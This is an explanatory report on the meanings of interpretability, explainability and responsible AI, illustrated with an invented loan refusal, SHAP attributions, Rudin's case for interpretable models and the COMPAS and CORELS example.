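# Explainable, interpretable and responsible AI: what each term means and whether they are interchangeable

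## The three terms and what each is meant to achieve

Explainability, interpretability and responsible AI are parts of one effort to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems understandable and the people who build and run them answerable. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model turns its inputs into its outputs. Explainability is the degree to which a system, or those who run it, can give a person an understandable account of its behaviour. Responsible AI covers the principles, duties and procedures by which organisations build and use AI with care for those affected. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for making AI behaviour understandable to people. Researchers in the field often use "interpretability" and "explainability" to mean the same thing.

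These are working definitions, and authors disagree about all of them. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that interpretability had no formal technical meaning, and *Responsible AI* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found no consensus on how to define responsible AI.

### A refused loan

An applicant asks a lender for a loan and the lender refuses. All the figures that follow are invented.

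In version one, the lender uses a points scorecard with three inputs. The applicant gets 15 points for income, 5 for a record with two missed payments and 20 for four years in the same job. The total is 40, and the pass mark is 55. The clerk handling the file can add up the points and see that a clean payment record, worth 25 points, would have brought the total to 60, enough for the loan.

Scorecards of this kind usually start out as a logistic regression, which Osterrieder's lecture notes on credit scoring (2025–2026) describe as the workhorse of the traditional trade. The model estimates the probability of default, PD, as

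PD(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β0 + β1x1 + … + βkxk))

where each x is an input and each β is a weight fitted to past loans. Inside the exponent the weighted inputs simply add up. A lender can therefore scale, shift and round them into whole points, a procedure that MathWorks' *About Credit Scorecards* sets out, and the clerk never has to see the formula.

In version two, the lender has replaced the scorecard with an ensemble of several hundred decision trees. Each tree is a small flowchart of yes-or-no questions, and the model combines the trees' results into one score between 0 and 1, the estimated chance that the applicant will repay. The lender requires at least 0.50, and this applicant scores 0.35. A clerk could trace any single tree, but nobody can keep several hundred in mind and see why their combined score is 0.35.

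So the lender runs an attribution method, a program that gives each input a share of the credit or blame for the score. The method here is SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. For any one applicant it writes the score as a sum:

f(x) = φ0 + Σφi

Here f(x) is the applicant's score, φ0 is the average score, which is the best guess before anyone knows anything about the applicant, and each φi is the amount by which one input moves the score up or down from there. With an average of 0.60, the applicant's income contributes −0.15, the missed payments −0.12 and job tenure +0.02:

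0.60 − 0.15 − 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.35

The −0.15 for income is an average. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time and records how far each shifts the expected score. Because inputs overlap, the size of the shift depends on the order. Suppose income lowers the score by 0.18 when added before the missed payments, but by only 0.12 when added after them, since the missed payments already reflect some of the same trouble. Each case occurs in half of the possible orders, so the average is 0.15. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations of this additive form, only one set of values meets three conditions. The values must sum to the model's actual output (local accuracy). An absent input must get zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, its value must not fall. These values are hard to compute exactly for most models, but *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019)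 presents a method for computing them exactly for decision trees.

The list looks much like the scorecard but supports far fewer conclusions. The scorecard gives everyone in the same income band the same 15 points, whereas the −0.15 applies only to this applicant. Someone with the same income and a clean record could have a different figure. The clerk also can't add back 0.12 and conclude that the applicant would have scored 0.47 without the missed payments. The 0.12 measures a distance from the average score. To find the score with a clean record, the clerk would have to run the model again with that input.

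The choice between the simple scorecard and the ensemble doesn't determine whether the lender tests for unfair refusals of some groups of people, names a manager responsible for the model, or offers an appeal to someone who can reverse the decision.

### A model a person can follow

Interpretability is a property of the model, but it is always relative to some reader. It serves people who have to check the model, including clerks, developers looking for mistakes, auditors and regulators. In a logistic regression, for example, a regulator can inspect every weight. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, gave interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression to train its credit models.

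Lipton describes a strict test of whether a model is transparent, called *simulatability*. A person must be able to take the input data and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation needed to produce the prediction. The clerk can do this in a few seconds with the three-input scorecard, but nobody can do it with the ensemble. Whether a model passes depends on its size as well as its type. A scorecard of four hundred lines would fail, and Lipton points out that a linear model with very many inputs, an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

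The scorecard might still pass a looser test, *decomposability*, which requires each input, weight and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. Lipton is wary of this test because a weight can change depending on which other inputs the model includes. For example, the link between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. Similarly, the points for job tenure might shrink or vanish if the lender added the applicant's age, so a clerk who reads a line of the scorecard as a fact about borrowers may well be misreading it.

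An inherently interpretable model is built so that a person can follow its whole calculation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) says this usually means restricting the model's form. The designer may allow only a handful of inputs, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, or may require that the score never fall as income rises. Rudin adds that no single definition of interpretability is enough because the right restriction varies by domain.

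The opposite is a black box. According to Rudin, a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend, like the ensemble, or because it is proprietary. So if the lender keeps the points in version one secret, the scorecard is a black box to the applicant, even though the clerk can still add it up.

A model can be easy to follow and still be unfair or wrong. A scorecard that deducted 20 points for living in a particular district would be as easy to add up as any other. The advantage is that anyone allowed to read it could see the deduction.

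### An account a person can use

Explainability is a property of the system together with the people who run it, since either may supply the explanation. It serves whoever receives the explanation, and recipients want different things. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) includes the audience in its definition because whether a model's reasons are clear depends on who is trying to understand them. In a lending decision, a developer may want the SHAP figures to three decimal places, while a regulator may want to know whether the lender has met a rule. The applicant probably wants a sentence such as "your income and your two missed payments counted most against you", and some idea of what to do next.

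In version one, the clerk can explain the decision by showing the applicant the sum on the scorecard. In version two, the lender needs a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. Such a method can often work without access to the model's internals, by feeding in chosen inputs and recording the outputs. Rudin objects to any reliance on post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions, but lenders with complex models have few other ways to give a reason.

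*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets four requirements for explainable AI. The system must give some evidence or reason for its output. The intended recipient must be able to understand this explanation. The explanation must correctly reflect how the system reached the output. Finally, the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its answer. The first requirement is deliberately weak, so an explanation can meet it even if it is wrong or unintelligible.

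Researchers distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it seems to a person, from its *faithfulness* (also called fidelity), which is how accurately it reflects what the model did. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) stresses that an explanation can have one without the other. If another applicant's low score came mostly from a postcode but the refusal letter gave income as the reason, most people would believe the letter. A printout of every branch in every tree would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that does not match the model's reasoning, and believes the explanation.

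The figures in the SHAP list add up to 0.35, but so would −0.05, −0.22 and +0.02, so a correct total is little evidence that the list is faithful to the model. Lundberg and Lee impose other conditions that only one set of values can meet, but those values still depend on how the method treats inputs that are supposed to be still unknown. One shortcut assumes that the inputs are independent, which income and job tenure rarely are. The list is therefore best taken as a fairly disciplined approximation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree in any case, because an explanation simpler than the model has to leave something out.

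Sun (2026) treats *utility* as a further dimension in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. An explanation has utility if it helps people do what they are trying to do. A letter could be both believable and accurate but lack utility because the applicant still doesn't know whether to contest the refusal or pay off the arrears and apply again next year.

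### An organisation that answers for what it does

Responsible AI, in the working sense, is a property of the lender. It serves everyone affected by the lender's decisions, including applicants who never ask for a reason. A lender achieves it by looking for harm, correcting what it finds and having someone who must answer for the result. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe responsible AI as a methodology for deploying AI in real organisations, with fairness, explainability and accountability at its core. Microsoft's version, which Zhang and colleagues draw on, has six principles: accountability, transparency, fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness. Zhang and colleagues also ask that AI systems be able to reason about human values and act on them, so their use of the term covers the systems as well as the organisation.

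Much of this work requires looking beyond a single decision. The lender has to compare many applicants to find out whether its model discriminates, for instance by checking whether it refuses one group more often than another with similar repayment prospects. Even a faithful SHAP list for one refusal cannot show that. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) accordingly treats fairness, accountability, and transparency with explainability as separate requirements, each with its own evaluation methods.

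Transparency here means that the people concerned with a system can get appropriate information about it. The lender might publish what data it trained the model on, how often the model errs and who approved it, and still give this applicant no reason for the refusal. NIST uses the word in much this way in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its risk management framework, and warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), an international standard, lists the kinds of information that different parties may need. Lipton instead uses the word to mean understanding the mechanism by which a model works, which is close to what interpretability means here.

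The standard definition of accountability comes from the study of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which concerns the accountability of European Union institutions, Bovens (2007) defines it as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" partly because many ombudsmen cannot impose formal penalties but still get people redress. Consequences must be possible, but the forum need not impose them. Publishing information is not enough to meet this definition, because no particular forum has to examine it.

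Researchers now apply the same scheme to algorithms. *Accountability Capture* (2025), a paper on record-keeping, uses it to determine when a company's logs contribute to accountability. It concludes that they do when they help someone give an account to a forum. In the loan example, the lender is the actor. The forum could be a financial supervisor, a court or an ombudsman, and the consequences could range from a fine to an order to reconsider the application. The applicant can ask questions but can only seek consequences by appealing or complaining to one of these bodies. In *LAAF*, a review of accountability for language models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) frame the practical question as who is responsible if the system causes harm, and what happens next.

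A forum can also demand a wider account than the one in the refusal letter. SHAP divides a score among the model's inputs, but a supervisor can ask why the lender chose this model and these inputs, why it set the threshold at 0.50, and whether anyone checked who was falling below it. Only the lender can answer those questions, because they concern its own conduct.

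## The case for using explainability and interpretability as one term

The working definitions distinguish interpretability from explainability, but many researchers use the terms interchangeably, some out of habit and others on purpose. Those who do it on purpose have better reasons than their critics suggest. Responsible AI remains a separate term because it describes how organisations behave.

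### How the two words merged

Explaining a computer's conclusions is an old problem that occupied the builders of expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) cites a 1984 book by Buchanan and Shortliffe on one of these programs, the medical system MYCIN. Interest in the problem then slowed. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) attributes its return to evidence that people were using AI systems little or not at all because of ethical concerns and a lack of trust.

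In machine learning, much of the new work was called interpretability. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) found more than 20,000 related publications on Google Scholar from the previous five years. Few authors had defined the word. Lipton (2016) suggested that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the word was ill-defined and claims made with it only sounded scientific. His reading of the literature pointed to the latter.

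Lipton's complaint was about the word "interpretability", and the survey that followed used it for two rather different things, transparency (a grasp of how the model works) and post-hoc explanation. By that classification, the SHAP list for the refused applicant is a kind of interpretability. Lipton wanted anyone who calls something interpretable to fix a specific definition and show that the model or method meets it, but didn't ask for a second word to separate transparency from post-hoc explanation.

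The term "explainable" spread partly because DARPA, the research agency of the US military, funded work in this area under the name Explainable AI, or XAI. The name already existed, and Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, credit it to van Lent and colleagues. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues take their starting definition of the field from DARPA's Gunning, who wanted techniques that would let people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. DARPA planned to produce "more explainable models" that still performed well. That phrase includes both models that are easy to follow by design and explanations added afterwards, so "explainable" applied to much the same methods as "interpretable".

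It is hard to say how much difference DARPA made. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues counted papers in Scopus, a database of research publications, in December 2019 and found that work on interpretable models had been appearing for years, while interest in techniques for explaining models spread through the research community only from 2017. That timing fits DARPA's programme, but it also fits the approach of new European data protection rules, which Doshi-Velez and Kim expected to give people a right to an explanation by 2018.

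Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability in terms of explanation. Drawing on Merriam-Webster's definition of "interpret", they describe it as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms" to a person. They call knowing why a lender rejected a particular loan application *local* interpretability, and knowing which patterns hold in general *global* interpretability. Under the working definitions in this report, the reason for a single rejection would count as explainability.

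Miller was more direct, writing, "I equate 'interpretability' with 'explainability'." Miller used both words to mean the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, a definition borrowed from Biran and Cotton. But Miller still distinguished this property from explanation and justification. An *explanation* is only one way to help someone understand a decision, since a designer can also make the decisions themselves easier to understand. A *justification* argues that a decision was good and need not describe how the system reached it. The lender could justify its refusal by pointing to the two missed payments even if they had barely affected the score.

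Word counts give some support to the idea that the terms had become interchangeable. In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) searched conference proceedings from 2007 to 2016 in language processing, neural networks, computer vision and cognitive science. They counted words containing "explain", "interpret" or "compreh" and adjusted the counts to make years and conferences comparable. They plotted only the "explain" words because the others followed a similar pattern.

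This is weak evidence that the words meant the same thing. A search for "explain" picks up every ordinary use of the verb, and cognitive science ranked far above the other fields, probably because it tries to explain minds. Doran and colleagues learned more from the words that appeared near these terms, which were often "features" and "examples" in language processing, and "methods", "algorithms" and "results" in neural network research. They concluded that researchers sometimes wanted to know how a system worked and sometimes how one input had led to one output, so they proposed separate names for systems that meet each need.

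### What people in the field say

In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen people who work on language technology, ten from industry and five from universities, between December 2023 and September 2024. They asked each person to define explainability and interpretability and explain how they differ.

Seven of the fifteen people called explainability and interpretability interchangeable, though even they thought explainability was the broader term. The others clearly distinguished the two. Ten of the fifteen said that explainability concerns a model's output, regardless of its internals, and ten said that interpretability means understanding the model itself, including its internals. So at least two of the seven who called the terms interchangeable must also have said that interpretability involves a model's internals.

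People can use two words interchangeably without contradicting their belief that the words differ in meaning. They may call the same thing on the road a "car" or a "vehicle" while knowing that not every vehicle is a car. Similarly, people who call explainability and interpretability interchangeable may mean only that swapping the words rarely causes trouble at work, which is a weaker claim than saying they have the same meaning.

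Dhaini and colleagues interviewed only fifteen of the 94 experts they approached, and they warn against generalising from the results. The interviewees were also asked for a difference between the terms, which may have led some to give one they don't normally observe. The practitioners used simpler and more consistent terminology than the researchers, which doesn't fit the idea that academics maintain a distinction industry has blurred. Most interviewees wanted common definitions, partly to help newcomers. Dhaini and colleagues themselves used "explainability" for both terms in the rest of the paper to keep the presentation simple.

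### Why some authors choose one word

Nauta and colleagues equated the terms "to ensure that we do not exclude work because of different terminology", a more pressing reason than simplicity. They were reviewing how researchers evaluate explanation methods, and collected 606 papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, of which 312 introduced a method. If they had included only work on "explainability", they would have had to decide what to do with papers that presented the same kind of method as "interpretable machine learning". Some authors distinguish the terms, but Nauta and colleagues found no consensus on the distinction, so any filter based on the words would have sorted papers by their authors' habits.

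Equating the words did not stop them from marking the difference between a scorecard and an explained black box. They do it with two symbols. Let f be the model and e the method that produces explanations. For an input x, the model's output is f(x) and the explanation of that output is e(f(x)), while e(f) is an explanation of the model as a whole. In the lender's second version, f is the ensemble of trees, e is SHAP, f(x) is 0.35 and e(f(x)) is the list of contributions. In the first version there is no separate method. The addition that produces the applicant's 40 points is also the account of how the 40 came about, so

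e = f

Nauta and colleagues call a model intrinsically interpretable or self-explaining if it provides its own explanations as well as predictions. Telling readers whether a model does this gives them the information a separate term was supposed to convey, without making them ask which author's definition applies.

They also object to treating either word as a yes-or-no label, because they see explainability as having many facets. They name twelve properties of a good explanation, including correctness, completeness and compactness. This may be the best argument for one term. Using two terms sorts methods into two groups, but methods in the same group can differ greatly. A scorecard can have three lines or four hundred, and a list of contributions can be faithful or misleading. Someone choosing a method needs to know about those differences too. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly say that a test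 of explanations should ideally depend only on the explanation's quality, whether the explanation is the model itself or something produced afterwards for a black box.

In *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020) describe machine-learning researchers who measure interpretability by computation and researchers in human-computer interaction who measure it with human subjects. They think all would benefit if their goals converged. This gives only limited support for using one term, because the groups can share goals without sharing a word, though a shared word might help them find each other's papers.

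### An umbrella with compartments

A company may have to satisfy one rule that requires explainability, another that requires interpretability and a third that requires transparency, even though the people who wrote the rules may have meant the same thing. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2025) address this problem in a joint technical specification, TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability*. In the introduction, they acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and attribute it to the number of communities involved. To help people comply with requirements "labelled one way or another", they adopt "explainability" as the umbrella term.

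The specification defines explainability as a property of an AI system that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the ..." the system's behaviour. The definition is broad. The property belongs to the whole system and not only to the model, so a good explanation screen counts. It is also relative to an audience, so the same system can be explainable to a developer but not to an applicant. A note adds that explainability methods include those that enable people to form interpretations as well as those that produce explanations. Under this note the scorecard also counts, because the clerk who adds up the points understands the refusal without being given an explanation.

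In a draft of March 2025, ISO/IEC used "behaviour" and "reasons" broadly. Behaviour included any observable effect of how a system makes decisions, so a high refusal rate in one district would count, as would a single refusal. Reasons could be of two kinds, and an explanation could express either. A *rationale* identifies causes that actually affected the decision, while a *justification* is information that would be enough to reach the decision, whether or not it played any part. If an applicant's postcode had caused a low score, but their income would have been enough for a refusal, a letter citing the income would still be an explanation under the draft.

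So the umbrella covers a great deal, and ISO/IEC relies on a taxonomy, a classified list of properties, to say what lies under it. The published specification sorts these properties under four headings:

- *What the audience needs*: its expertise, for example, and the completeness and depth of the explanation.
- *The form of the explanation*: numeric, visual, textual, structured, based on examples, or an interactive tool.
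- *The technical approach*: empirical analysis, post-hoc interpretation, inherently interpretable components, or a system whose architecture or task makes it explainable.
- *Technical constraints on the method*: how generic it is, for example, and what it requires by way of transparency and display.

The distinction that the umbrella term drops reappears under technical approach, where post-hoc interpretation and inherently interpretable components are separate entries. Under the March draft's quite strict definition, a model has *intrinsic interpretability* if its structure or content holds its criteria and decision process in an intelligible way. Access alone is not enough, and according to a note, millions of parameters would not usually qualify. In the draft, a model without this property is an *opaque box*, and a system from which an outsider can obtain only the outputs is a *closed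 box*. In these terms, one of Rudin's two sorts of black box, the lender's ensemble, is an opaque box, and the other, a scorecard behind a secret interface, is a closed box.

### The complaint against merging

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call swapping the terms an "interchangeable misuse" that keeps the field from finding common ground. They argue that interpretability is a passive characteristic, the level at which a model makes sense to a human observer, while explainability is active and covers anything a model does to clarify its internal functions. The clerk can understand the scorecard as it is, but someone has to run SHAP to get the list.

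"Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): Concepts, Taxonomies, Opportunities and Challenges toward Responsible AI" reasonably distinguishes interpretability, a passive property of a model, from explainability, an active one, but it doesn't apply the distinction consistently. Its list of definitions describes interpretability as the ability to explain, or to give meaning in terms a human can understand. This is nearly Doshi-Velez and Kim's wording, and it makes interpretability sound active, because explaining is an activity. A little later, the paper makes explainability its main design objective because it is the broader concept. This doesn't refute the distinction, but it suggests that readers can't rely on the two words alone to convey it, even in a paper that sets out to keep them apart.

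Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, the interviewees and ISO/IEC all treat explainability as the broader term, whereas Lipton treated post-hoc explanation as a branch of interpretability. A rule that one term is broader than the other would therefore help only readers who knew which author they were reading.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023), a manifesto by nineteen researchers, describes two camps. One holds that attempts to define terms such as explainability and interpretability are futile, impossible, counterproductive or unnecessary, and that earlier attempts have failed. The other offers explicit definitions that separate the terms. Longo and colleagues side with the second camp, arguing that unclear terms can hinder progress and make it harder for disciplines to work together. At a minimum, they propose that authors always state what they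 mean. More ambitiously, they propose settling the definitions permanently by collecting and comparing current uses, then judging them against agreed criteria. They warn against inventing new uses, which would probably add to the confusion.

Miller, Nauta and colleagues, and ISO/IEC are the best advocates of using one term. Unlike those who have given up on definitions, they all state what they mean, which already meets the manifesto's minimal demand. They disagree with the manifesto only over whether the settled vocabulary needs a separate meaning for each word. The manifesto does not measure the harm of merging the terms. It argues that ambiguity is an obstacle, but an author who openly equates the two words and then describes the method in detail has removed most of the ambiguity.

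### The umbrella applied to the refused loan

Under the ISO/IEC definition, both versions of the lender's system can be explainable, because the clerk can comprehend the reasons for the refusal from the scorecard and may be able to do so from the SHAP list. The properties distinguish the two versions, and the table applies several of them as defined in the March draft. In that draft, *simulatability* is close to Lipton's test of the same name, and *behavioural accuracy* means that the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions.

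| Property | Scorecard | Ensemble with SHAP list |
|---|---|---|
| Technical approach | Inherently interpretable | Post hoc |
| Scope | Global: the same points for everyone | Local: this applicant only |
| Form | Numeric | Numeric |
| Simulatability | The clerk can score any applicant | The clerk can check this total but can't score anyone else |
| Behavioural accuracy | Agrees with every decision | Agrees with this decision |
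| Kind of reason | Rationale | Rationale only if the list is faithful |

The top row of the table already covers the distinction that a second term would make. In the working sense, the scorecard is interpretable and the ensemble is not, and the row shows this by listing the scorecard as "inherently interpretable" and the ensemble as "post hoc". The other rows add information that a second term would leave out. If the scorecard grew to four hundred lines, someone might still call it interpretable out of habit, but its entry for simulatability would have to change.

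Behavioural accuracy compares outcomes, so it doesn't distinguish a faithful list from an unfaithful one that arrives at the same 0.35. The difference would show only in the last row, and to fill that in honestly the lender would have to test whether the list is faithful to the model. A second term would not have helped, because both lists are post-hoc explanations of the same ensemble.

A single term works less well when nobody states the system's specific properties. Suppose the lender tells its supervisor only that the system is explainable. Because that is true of both versions, the supervisor can't tell whether a clerk is able to follow the model. If the lender used two words with fixed meanings, "interpretable" would answer that question, but only if the supervisor gave the words the same meanings. A supervisor who had learned the word from Doshi-Velez and Kim could hear "interpretable"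 and accept the SHAP list as enough.

People who can agree on two definitions could instead agree on a list of properties, which would be more informative but is long and easy to omit. Reviews and catalogues of methods describe these properties anyway, so using one term loses little there. But under a contract or rule that only requires explainability, a lender can provide whichever kind is cheaper. If the drafter wants a model that a clerk can follow from start to finish, they have to name that property, which ISO/IEC's vocabulary lists as intrinsic interpretability.

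## The case for separating interpretable models from explained black boxes

A lender whose contract requires only an "explainable" system can keep its ensemble of decision trees and attach a list of SHAP values to each refusal. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations shouldn't be allowed to do this when the stakes are high. Rudin also complains that recent reviews of the field miss the "chasm" between interpretability and explainability, so the dispute is partly about words.

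Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of what the black box does. If it reproduced everything, the lender could discard the black box and use the second model. Since the lender keeps the black box, the two must differ somewhere, and wherever they differ the explanation is wrong. People who receive an explanation can't tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones, so they have little reason to trust it or the model behind it. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for inherently interpretable models, whose own calculations serve as the explanation. The restriction to high stakes matters because even one error could be too many in such decisions. Machine learning developed on lower-stakes tasks, such as reading handwriting and placing online advertisements, according to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote.

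### A stand-in for the lender's model

Suppose the lender trains a short decision tree to imitate its ensemble and then runs both on 1,000 applicants. The figures are invented.

| | Stand-in refuses | Stand-in approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble refuses | 340 | 60 | 400 |
| Ensemble approves | 40 | 560 | 600 |

The two models agree on 340 + 560 = 900 of the 1,000 applicants, or 90%, but at least 100 people get an explanation that doesn't fit their decision. For 60 of them, the lender has refused the loan and the stand-in can only be used to produce reasons for granting it. If the lender writes only to the people it refuses, the explanation fails for 60 out of 400, or 15%.

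The lender can find these 100 people by comparing the two models' outputs before it sends a letter. The other 900 are harder to deal with, because agreement on the outcome doesn't show that the two models used the same inputs. Suppose the ensemble uses years in the current job and has no access to age. Young applicants usually have short job histories, so a stand-in that splits people by age could agree with the ensemble most of the time. If the lender based its letter on the stand-in, it would falsely tell a 23-year-old that it refused them for being young. Conversely, if the ensemble did use age, a stand-in built on job tenure would hide it. Comparing outcomes for existing applicants can't distinguish these cases, so the lender would need a proper test of faithfulness.

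Rudin's argument has a gap, however, because an account of a single decision can be exactly true without being able to replace the model. The lender might tell the applicant, "With no missed payments you would have scored 0.52 and got the loan," and check this by running the ensemble again with only that input changed. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a change in the inputs that would have reversed the decision. Rudin objects that such explanations are often unhelpful, not that they have to be false. Several different changes might have secured the loan, and the applicant needs to hear about the easiest, which could be saving more money for one person and getting a better-paid job for another. The lender rarely knows which is easiest, and the applicant may find out halfway through that a pay rise is harder to get than it looked.

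An explanation can also be accurate and still leave out too much. Rudin's example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that a neural network relies on. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps showed which part of the image the network used, but not how it used it. Rudin would stop calling such outputs explanations and use plainer names, such as "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

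### COMPAS and a list of three rules

Rudin's main example of a stand-in that uses the wrong inputs is a linear model of COMPAS scores. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a proprietary score that estimates how likely a person is to be arrested again, and US courts use it in bail and parole decisions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted the linear model, with race among the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history.

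Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a linear model of COMPAS that gets their effect slightly wrong may give race some weight to compensate, even if COMPAS never uses race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't depend on race beyond those correlations. That wouldn't make it fair, since a score can produce worse results for Black defendants without taking race as an input. But ProPublica's model couldn't show which inputs COMPAS uses, and outsiders couldn't check because the formula is a trade secret.

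As an alternative, Rudin gives a rule list that a program called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) learned from data on Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
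4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, this list has similar rates of true and false alarms to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A judge can apply the list in a few seconds. It predicts "no arrest" for a 30-year-old with two prior offences and for a 19-year-old woman with a clean record, but "arrest" for a 19-year-old man with a clean record. Many people would call that unjust, and they can argue so in court because they can read the rule.

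CORELS finds such lists by searching for the one with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

λ is the penalty for each rule in a list. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the program uses mathematical results to eliminate most of them without checking them. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

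A short list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of the entries on a 130-entry form, as Rudin supposes, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake per form is about 73% (1 − 0.99^130). COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to weigh for themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know about this omission, which they would see at once in a published list.

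However, COMPAS is a better argument against secrecy than against complexity. By Rudin's own account, experts designed it from surveys without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if the company published it. Disclosure might therefore be enough for COMPAS, but not for the lender's ensemble, because a clerk couldn't follow the score even with a printout of its several hundred trees.

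### Three kinds of transparency

Rudin accepts that interpretability comes in degrees. Models range from those in which a person can see how all the inputs work together to those with a single light constraint, such as a score that may never fall as income rises. Lipton's three kinds of transparency help to place a model within this range. They are *simulatability* (a person can follow the whole calculation), *decomposability* (a person can make sense of each part) and *algorithmic transparency* (people understand how the training algorithm behaves and can prove things about its results).

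Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on one solution, even with new data. Lipton writes that no such guarantee exists for deep neural networks. The guarantee gives some reassurance to a lender that refits its logistic regression every month, but it doesn't help a clerk understand why one applicant was rejected.

Later authors have changed the scheme. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) describes algorithmic transparency as understanding the procedure by which a model produces its output. Its example is the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new case the label of the most similar past case. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues arrange the three kinds as nested levels, so a simulatable model always has the other two properties. For Lipton, a model can have one property without another. For example, a linear model may need heavily engineered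 inputs to match a neural network, in which case its training is well understood but its inputs mean nothing to a reader.

Lipton's complaint about unwieldy rule lists applies directly to Rudin's preferred models. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* also notes that nobody can work out a decision in their head from a very large number of simple rules.

Rudin replies that a model can be long while the reason for any one decision stays short. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions. One might be "at least four bad past trades", and another "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". If an applicant meets the second condition, the lender can show them that line alone, and it fully explains the refusal whatever else is on the list. Lipton allows for something similar with decision trees, since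 a balanced tree with 1,024 endpoints needs only ten yes-or-no questions for each applicant.

This works well for the refused applicant, although one who clears the delinquency may find that another line also applied. It works less well for others, such as a supervisor who has to read the whole list to judge whether it is fair. A long list of this kind is therefore simulatable one decision at a time, which may be enough for a refusal letter.

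Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, go further and treat opacity as a continuous spectrum that depends on the reader's background knowledge. If they are right, no sharp line separates interpretable models from black boxes. Rudin's argument can still hold, because it depends on whether the lender hands over the calculation that produced the decision or the output of a separate method, which is usually easy to establish.

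### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

Rudin's advice would have a drawback if interpretable models made more mistakes, as many people assume they do. DARPA's 2016 announcement of its explainable AI programme included a chart in which accuracy falls as explainability rises, but Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units.

Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful inputs, such as income or number of past arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the team worked with free-text trouble tickets, inspection reports and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Performance improved much more when the team read the models to find and correct problems in the data. The most accurate models the team found were sparse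 ones with meaningful inputs.

Credit scoring supplies another case. In 2018 FICO ran a competition whose entrants had to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain it. Rudin was part of a team that submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize for it. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable and the explained models on FICO's data. The winning entry was an additive model, which in its simplest form looks like this:

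score = β0 + g1(income) + g2(missed payments) + g3(job tenure)

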